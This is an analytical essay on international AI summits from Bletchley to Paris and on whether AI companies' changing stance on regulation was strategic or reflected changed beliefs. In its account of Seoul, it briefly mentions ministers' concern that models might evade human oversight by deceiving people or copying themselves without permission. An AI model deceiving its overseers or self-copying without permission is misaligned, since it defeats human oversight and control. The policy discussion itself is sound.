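South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain, which had hosted the first at Bletchley six months earlier. On May 21, 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals", according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Safety, which had been the focus at Bletchley, was now one of three goals.

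Yet the governments were more specific about catastrophic risk in Seoul than they had been at Bletchley. In a statement the next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

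In the same Seoul statement, a few paragraphs below the passage on biological weapons, ministers asked developers to consider how much energy their systems used and welcomed efforts to retrain workers. Both subjects were therefore part of the summit series before Paris, although people often credit Paris with introducing them.

Sixteen companies also made voluntary promises in Seoul, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with China's Zhipu.ai and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below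 them. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company also promised to publish its safety framework by the French summit.

On paper this went much further than the White House commitments of 2023, which did not say when a company should stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany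 them.

Meta's conduct shows how much it mattered that the Seoul commitments were voluntary. Meta signed them in May, and in June it complained to California lawmakers that SB 1047 would require developers to meet standards that didn't exist. The commitments let Meta write its own standard, but under SB 1047 a court could have found that standard inadequate.

The companies mostly did what they had promised by the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the week before the Paris summit opened. By then the number of signatories had grown to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. OpenAI used the Paris summit to report on how it had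 met its earlier commitments. The Paris statement did not include the proposals on thresholds that governments were supposed to produce.

### The Paris statement

France and India chaired the third summit, called the AI Action Summit, on February 10 and 11, 2025. About sixty countries and regional bodies signed its closing statement. The text was nearly final before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Council sent to EU member states on February 7, had "XX" where the number of countries would go. The February 11 version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has "over 100" there.

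Set beside the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Seoul ministerial statement, the differences are plain:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic harm | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | No mention; names risks to "information integrity" |
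| Testing | Developers responsible for testing; governments to develop tools for it | Safety institutes to share test data and write guidelines | No plan for testing; notes the companies' earlier commitments |
| Inclusion | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | One of three goals | First on the list of priorities; a new platform for public-interest AI |
| Energy | Clean energy as something AI could help with | Developers to consider AI's own energy use | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
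| Jobs | Employment as one area where AI is already in use | Retraining workers | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work |

The governments that signed the Paris statement wrote that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in it. They did not deny that AI could be catastrophic, but they treated safety as work that others had done at earlier summits, and the only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity.

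This text's priorities include innovation and growth, but also narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable, so "opportunity" doesn't quite describe it either. The talk of opportunity and investment came mainly from the speeches.

The new American administration probably had little to do with the Paris summit's omission of catastrophic risk, because France had chosen a different subject. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page listed three objectives: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI; AI that does less damage to the environment; and effective and inclusive governance. The organizers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". The organizers had consulted 800 companies and civil society organizations, and reported that people around the world wanted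 a say in how AI was designed and governed.

The scientific work governments began at Bletchley also continued. On January 29, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, Bengio and about a hundred other experts published the first full International AI Safety Report, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. It covered biological and cyber misuse, jobs, privacy, the environment and loss of control. The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was and when it might happen. In Seoul, ministers had said they looked forward to having the report before the French summit, but the Paris statement doesn't refer to it.

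### What the leaders said in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance made the sharpest break with the earlier focus on safety. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which an earlier summit was named for. He argued that restricting AI's development now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. He predicted that AI would never replace human beings and thought that industry leaders who worried about replacing workers had missed the point. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

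Vance also warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He said the people demanding the most aggressive rules were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a reasonable question to ask about a licensing agency like the one Altman had proposed, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a rule can protect both incumbents and the public.

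The main danger Vance described was that foreign states might get hold of American AI. He accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance, and promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He said much less about what AI might do on its own or in the hands of a terrorist.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had spent the previous evening courting investors. He announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centers (Macron, 2025). He promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". He also called for speed ("Let's rush") and promised to simplify regulation in France and across Europe. Data centers would get the same streamlined treatment that had allowed France to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral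 on schedule.

The next day, after Vance had left, Macron defended regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that he wanted rules so that people would trust AI and not reject it as unreliable. Macron's two speeches are compatible, since he could want fewer procedures and still want some rules, but quoting only one would misrepresent his position.

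Fortune (2025) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance. She still called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety", but she treated some people's expectation that models would approach human reasoning within a year as a reason to move faster. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) added €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Part of the money would go to "gigafactories", computing centers large enough to train very large models.

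She defended the AI Act partly on the grounds of simplicity, because it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. She added that "safety is in the interest of business" and that the EU would cut red tape. A month later, OpenAI and Google made a similar argument against separate state laws in America, but they did not ask Congress for an equivalent of the AI Act.

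### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States never gave its reasons for not signing the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. That fits Vance's speech, in which he attacked "ideological bias" in AI and European rules on online speech. If the report is right, the administration objected to what France had added to the summit series rather than to the passage on safety, which by then had too little substance to be controversial.

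Britain's stated objection was that the text was too weak. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of it but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

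There are reasons to doubt that the British refusal was a protest on behalf of the Bletchley agenda, as this suggests. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that the prime minister's office said on the day that the text "did not reflect the UK’s policy positions on opportunity and security", so security wasn't the whole complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal because it might keep open the chance to work closely with the United States.

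The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. PYMNTS reported that a British government source blamed particular wording that Britain had been unable to change, but it did not identify the wording. The security objection is credible, because the text doesn't address security. But Britain did not say publicly what it had asked for, as a government that mainly wanted stronger language on catastrophic risk could have done.

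### The United States after Paris

Trump had revoked Biden's executive order before the Paris summit. On January 23 he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan, and Vance told the delegates in Paris that the plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23. It recommended removing regulations that held AI back, speeding up permits for data centers, and considering a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give that state federal money for AI.

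The same plan contains much that a reader of Vance's speech would not expect. In it, the White House acknowledged that nobody understands well how frontier systems work internally, and that the most powerful ones might soon pose new risks of cyberattacks and of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons development. It called for the federal government to evaluate frontier models for such risks, for research into controlling AI systems, and for screening the customers of DNA synthesis companies.

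The former AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Commerce Department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's instructions were to work with companies on voluntary agreements and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September OpenAI and Anthropic described continuing joint work with the center and its British counterpart, whose testers had found security flaws in their products.

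The American government stopped requiring frontier firms to report to it and stopped using the word "safety", but it kept testing their models for some of the catastrophic risks on Bletchley's list. How big a change this was depends mostly on how much one trusts the companies, because they could now decide whether to hand over alarming test results.

### Britain after Paris

Britain's change began before the Paris summit. On January 13, 2025, the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and backed all 50 of its recommendations, which included zones with faster planning approval for data centers and a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. The plan's author, the investor Matt Clifford, had also helped to organize the Bletchley summit as the previous prime minister's representative, so safety and opportunity did not always have separate advocates.

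On February 14, three days after declining to sign in Paris, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff kept testing frontier models, so the change made almost no difference to people worried about catastrophic risk, but those worried about discrimination had reason to complain.

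Britain's position changed least on legislation. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross wrote that ministers were still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", while promising to minimize the burden on businesses. By the end of the year they had neither introduced a bill nor dropped the promise to legislate.

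### The European Union and China after Paris

The Commission acted on the promise to cut red tape the same day von der Leyen spoke. Its work program, adopted on February 11, listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, promised at the summit to simplify the bloc's rules and apply them in a business-friendly way, according to China Daily's *France, EU promise to cut red tape on AI* (2025).

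But the AI Act continued to take effect. Its bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2, and its duties for general-purpose models followed on August 2. All developers of these models had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models posed "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, also had to test them, reduce the risks they found, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it covered models already on sale. The Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until August 2026, but the duties were binding from the start. In the year of the Paris summit, the EU therefore put into effect stricter rules on frontier models than any that existed at the time of Bletchley.

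Pressure for simpler rules grew through the autumn. In Berlin on November 18, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for "radical simplification", Science|Business reported. The next day the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job or loan applicants. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The delay did not cover the duties for frontier models.

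China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Paris statement. It also sent officials to Seoul, but it does not appear among the signatories of the ministerial statement there, which had detailed passages on weapons and loss of control. In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that China wanted to work with other countries on AI security and on building a "community with a shared future for mankind", according to PYMNTS. China's support for the Bletchley and Paris texts is very weak evidence of how dangerous its leaders thought AI was, because neither text required China to do anything.

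### Missed opportunity or correction?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity on the day it ended. He thought AI was advancing too quickly for governments to give so little time to its security risks and the economic disruption it might cause. The head of AI at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, told the BBC that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI by refusing to sign the summit's declaration.

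Others welcomed the change of subject, for reasons that had little in common. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance, whose government had refused to sign the summit statement, for rejecting precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

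Critics of the safety agenda who wanted more regulation liked the statement itself better. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's shift away from the earlier safety framing but regretted that the summit had done so little about governance. The case for that shift is that most people harmed by AI will experience it as a rejected application, a lost job or a higher electricity bill, and that a summit about hypothetical weapons, attended mainly by rich countries and their largest companies, gives those people no voice.

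This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda but a weaker one for removing safety, because the Seoul ministers had covered energy, retraining and inclusion in the same few pages as biological weapons. Defenders of Paris could answer that the expert report and the network of national institutes now dealt with safety, so a summit statement didn't need to repeat their work. But the proposals on thresholds were supposed to be ready for Paris, and governments had not assigned them to anyone else.

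The correction also had little effect on what governments did next. In 2025 they cut back their work on the present harms that Paris was meant to emphasize more than they cut back the testing that came out of Bletchley. During the summit, Brian Chen of Data & Society, an American nonprofit, worried that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the AI Act's protections, the Gulf Times reported. Over the following months the EU dropped its liability proposal and moved to delay the rules on hiring and lending. Britain took bias out of its institute's remit, and the American action plan recommended deleting references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. All three kept testing frontier models for catastrophic misuse or required companies to do it.

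## The case that the shift was strategic

OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023, when they had no bill to back or oppose, and two years later both argued against prior approval. One explanation is that their incentives changed and their public statements followed, while their beliefs about the danger stayed the same. People who accept this explanation disagree about whether the 2023 warnings were sincere. Some think executives staged them to win trust, create excitement about their products or get rules that would burden smaller rivals. Others think the executives meant the warnings and toned them down once rules came close.

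### Staged warnings

Critics accused AI companies of self-interest almost as soon as the companies began warning about AI risk. Eleven days after Altman's Senate testimony, The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) questioned the industry's enthusiasm for regulation. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, told The Australian Financial Review that the biggest companies hoped the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" would trigger strict regulation and shut down competition, Business Insider reported. He had in mind "burdensome licensing requirements", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), and Altman and Brad Smith had both asked for licensing.

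In a post of October 29, 2023, which DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun of Meta wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He feared that regulation would destroy open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of what everyone reads and watches. Fortune (2023) reported his view that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted rules that favored their own models. But LeCun also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex", a belief among the leading companies that only they could be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. This second explanation implies that the companies were sincere, though possibly mistaken.

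The accusation came from the White House two years later, when its AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, wrote on October 14, 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. He was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a statement rebutting what he called inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies. He said he strongly agreed with Vance that AI policy should maximize helpful applications and minimize harmful ones.

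Anthropic had just endorsed SB 53, whose main duties fall on the largest developers, so that law is a poor example of a rule that badly hurts startups. But Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, and a startup may reasonably fear that the next law will cover smaller developers.

Other critics think the executives wanted publicity more than regulation. An executive who says his product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records the complaint that talk of extinction "hijacks" the conversation and helps the companies recruit. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman himself made a similar accusation after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as better than humans at breaking through computer security.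 The accusation shows that the head of one frontier firm finds it believable that another would use this tactic, though it is no evidence of his own motives in 2023.

Many of the accusers also had something to gain. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of corporate figures whose complaints about regulatory capture suit their own interests, and cites LeCun as an example. Meta, then his employer, gave away its model weights, which a licensing regime might have prevented. The same caution applies to the defenders. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack, and said that his venture firm had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

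### Muted warnings

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI researchers, accused the company of hypocrisy in August 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed an actual bill, and that the bill mostly required what developers had already promised at the White House and in Seoul. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterized its position and repeated its preference for federal rules. According to Digital Trends, they answered that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation and could override California's law if it ever did. That is a good reply to OpenAI's argument for federal rules, because a state law needn't have stopped Congress from passing its own.

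Saunders and Kokotajlo's complaint was about what Altman did, so it doesn't depend on whether he had been sincere. There is some reason to think he had been. The sentence Blumenthal read back to him in 2023, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, comes from a February 2015 blog post. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Altman had no AI product to promote or AI regulator to influence. This isn't conclusive, since within a year he was recruiting researchers to a lab that promised to develop AI safely, and alarm about AI would have helped him recruit them.

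Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, has come to doubt that Altman meant what he said. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025), he describes Altman's "about-face" and writes, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." Marcus now thinks Altman is very good at working out what people want to hear and telling them, and points out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking senators for regulation. Ng describes a plan to keep out competitors, but on Marcus's account Altman needn't have had any plan beyond pleasing the senators.

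### Cheap talk and capture

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be true and useful when speaker and listener want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. It is harder to rely on when their interests differ. A company that feared AI and a company that only wanted to look responsible would both have told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was critical, so senators couldn't tell from the statement which kind of company they were hearing from, and readers of the transcript can't either.

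Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that successfully lobbies for a rule that benefits the public has not captured the regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related warning that a rule can match what one group wanted without that group having captured the regulator.

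In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies support strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep newcomers out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied this to AI when the heads of the leading labs again backed regulation in July 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, and startups did not. Later scholars widened the idea to cover companies that weaken or prevent rules. Under this broader definition, a company could be attempting capture whether it asks for licensing rules or fights a safety bill.

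*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is easy for industry to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know much less than those companies do. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and most of those experts work for the companies. The article warns that public anxiety, though understandable, can rush lawmakers into relying on company experts.

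### When a company endorses a rule

A small model makes the muted-warning account more precise. Suppose that endorsing a rule brings a company a reputational gain, R, whether or not the rule passes. The endorsement also raises the chance that the rule passes by d. If it passes, the company bears a cost, C, and gets a benefit, B, from living with less risk, including the risk that a rival causes a disaster. The company endorses the rule when

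R + dB > dC

or, rearranged, when R > d(C − B).

As an invented example, let R be 50, B be 0 and C be 1,000. If endorsing the rule raises its chances by one percentage point (d = 0.01), the company gains 50 in reputation and takes on an expected cost of 10, so it endorses. If endorsing raises them by ten points (d = 0.1), the expected cost is 100, so the company does better to withhold its endorsement. The same arithmetic can favor active opposition. If the company loses 50 in reputation by opposing the rule but lowers its chances by ten points, it saves an expected 100 and comes out ahead. The company's choice switches at d = 0.05, with no change in its belief about the danger.

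If a second company has the same R and C but a B of 1,200, it gains more from the lower risk than it pays for the rule. It endorses the rule in both cases, and has more reason to as d rises.

| Company (invented numbers) | d | R + dB | dC | Net gain from endorsing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B = 0 | 0.01 | 50 | 10 | 40 | Endorse |
| B = 0 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 | −50 | Oppose |
| B = 1,200 | 0.01 | 62 | 10 | 52 | Endorse |
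| B = 1,200 | 0.1 | 170 | 100 | 70 | Endorse |

Here d is how much the company's own support changes the chance that the rule passes. In May 2023 there was no bill, so d was close to zero and any company could praise licensing for the sake of R. In August 2024, when SB 1047 was nearing the governor's desk, a letter from OpenAI might have affected the outcome. Once a law is signed, d falls to zero. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom had signed it, when praise could no longer add to Meta's costs.

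R can change too. A call for regulation that impressed senators in 2023 would have gained a company little support in the White House of 2025. If R turns negative, the first company in the table won't speak up even when d is trivial.

### What opposition reveals

In the model, a company opposes a rule only if B is smaller than C for that company and that rule. A company can oppose a rule and still think AI is dangerous, because B depends on how dangerous AI is, how much the rule would reduce the danger, and how much of the resulting benefit the company would count as its own. A badly designed rule has a low B however great the danger, so a chief executive who is terrified of AI might still oppose a bill he considers useless.

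Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047 warned of catastrophe but withheld support for the bill. The policy researcher Dean Ball, who has no frontier firm to protect, holds a similar combination of views. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he accepts that the practices of frontier firms pose unique risks to society but argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers who volunteer for scrutiny. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

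C also differs between companies. Meta's C was unusually high under SB 1047 because it gave its models away, so its opposition to the bill is weak evidence of what it believed about AI risk.

The model also covers the accusation that companies want regulation as a barrier to competitors. If a rule hurts a company's rivals enough, the company profits from it, and C becomes negative. Such a company behaves like the second one in the table, supporting the rule more strongly as d rises. This makes it hard to judge motives from endorsements, because a company seeking a barrier and a company afraid of catastrophe will both back a bill that is about to pass.

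Companies can also benefit from rules that bind them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and specialists adapt it for particular uses. Weak regulation of the specialists alone can backfire. But suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can leave them all better off than no regulation would, because the standards commit each of them to a level of safety. If frontier firms were in this situation, asking for regulation would be both self-interested and good for the public.

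The model fits Marcus's explanation better than Ng's. If OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors, they should have pushed harder for it as regulation became more likely. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and Microsoft's public silence on it don't settle this, because the bill exempted cheaper models and so would have burdened the largest developers while protecting them from hardly anyone. The May 2025 hearing is better evidence, because both companies spoke against the kind of prior approval they had once proposed. A company that had asked for licenses mainly to help its reputation would do that, but one that wanted to lock out competitors probably wouldn't, unless it had decided that the barrier no longer justified the delays to its own models.

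### How industry influences policy

Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues were worried about too little regulation. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked what the companies wanted from policy, showed the interviewees a table of ways to influence it, and asked which of these mattered most.

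The most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers talk about. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, presenting safety and innovation as opposites, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then became the starting point for legislation. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics through funding and access to computing power came up in 10.

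Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One said developers had yet to make money from their products and weren't currently trying to protect them through regulation. Another said talk of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because the cost of training already keeps most competitors out. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company asks the government to require what the company already does, so that it spends nothing to comply and its competitors have to catch up.

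These interviews are useful evidence of companies' methods but less so of their motives. The few interviewees were outsiders inferring what companies wanted, and they spoke before SB 1047 had advanced. Most also said US AI policy did not yet amount to regulatory capture.

Press coverage points the same way. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Narratives that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. The total doesn't mean much, because a method that sorts news stories into types of capture will find capture. The prominence of complaints about regulation is more interesting, because the articles covered the period when executives were supposedly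 scaring governments into regulating.

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 requests by US agencies for views on AI, and found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, so they don't appear to have been overwhelming officials with technical material. Influence through private meetings can't be checked in the same way, because those meetings leave no comparable record.

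### Safety research as an argument against rules

A company can keep talking about danger while trying to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that it can use its safety work to steer governments toward voluntary rules. They borrow a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain how file-sharing programs affected copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law, for instance by designing software that falls outside its definitions, and changing the law, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge compare how companies describe a technology in policy submissions, safety frameworks and blog posts with how that technology affects regulation.

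Their best example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe the tests that trigger safeguards under their voluntary frameworks as rigorous, but call the science of testing "nascent" when governments propose binding rules. OpenAI did so in a response to the US government in 2023. Anthropic told California in 2024 that the early state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help pay for more research on testing, which makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific and gives governments another reason to wait.

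Yew and Judge have found a real tension, but not quite a contradiction, because a test can be good enough to make a careful company pause and still be too unreliable to justify a fine. Anthropic's July 2024 letter also proposed legal duties, so the company was not using the argument to ask for purely voluntary rules. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal of a voluntary partnership fits the pattern better. Yew and Judge describe what the safety techniques do for the companies, without claiming that the techniques are ineffective. Their description could be true even of a company whose staff fully believe its warnings.

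### Objections

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out as a formal argument the claim that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by distracting from present harms, then tests each premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Technology executives dominate policy debates, but so do executives in many other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. The paper also argues that a company that deliberately frightened the public with warnings of extinction would probably face more regulation, including of its current products.

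One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the paper isn't neutral. Its argument about risk still deserves weight, since California's legislators later wrote a bill against the harms executives had described. But Altman limited his own exposure by asking for licenses only for future models, and executives sometimes adopt strategies that backfire. The argument makes it less likely that the warnings were staged, but doesn't rule it out.

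Many of the people who warned of extinction also had nothing to sell. The academics who signed the May 2023 statement did not stand to profit from a licensing regime, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that month mainly to criticize the industry freely. Companies evidently did not invent the fear. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. Economists call such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the days when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. The professors' sincerity is therefore a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is little evidence that the executives who signed with them were sincere.

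If fear sold AI, one would also expect more companies to have used it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. His statement counts against the idea of an industry-wide campaign of fear, but it fits poorly with Microsoft's proposal for licensing a few weeks earlier.

The accusation of strategy can also become impossible to disprove. A critic who doesn't commit to one version of it can call any warning hype and any silence concealment, and can call both support for a bill and opposition to it capture. To make the accusation testable, the critic has to name a particular company and motive. If Altman staged his warnings in 2023, he should have sounded less worried in private than in public that year, and if he muted them in 2025, he should have sounded more worried in private. A company seeking a barrier to competitors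 should back a rule more firmly as it gets closer to passing, provided the rule burdens its rivals more. Anthropic was more supportive of SB 53 than of SB 1047, but a sincere fear of catastrophe would also predict that, as would the fact that SB 53 had lighter requirements.

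## The case that beliefs changed

People also stop supporting a rule because they have learned something. Between 2023 and 2025, an executive or official could have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is, whether licensing would reduce the danger, or whether American restraint would let China take the lead. Any of these changes can turn a supporter of licensing into an opponent, but only the first should alter what they say about risk. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people might oppose a licensing agency because they expect it to be slow and easy to evade. Or they might expect it to work but think China would use the delay to get ahead. In either case, they should keep warning about AI.

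In the model of when a company endorses a rule, losing faith in licensing or becoming less afraid of AI lowers B, the benefit the company expects from the rule. Fear of China raises C, the cost. Strategic repositioning changes d and R without changing beliefs.

### The reasons Altman and Smith gave

Altman gave his most direct explanation on April 11, 2025, four weeks before he told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked him on stage whether he still believed in the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. "I have learned more about how the government works," Altman replied, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. "I don't think this is quite the right policy proposal." Asked what the right one was, he said that very advanced models needed external safety testing, and that the companies might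 put together the framework for it.

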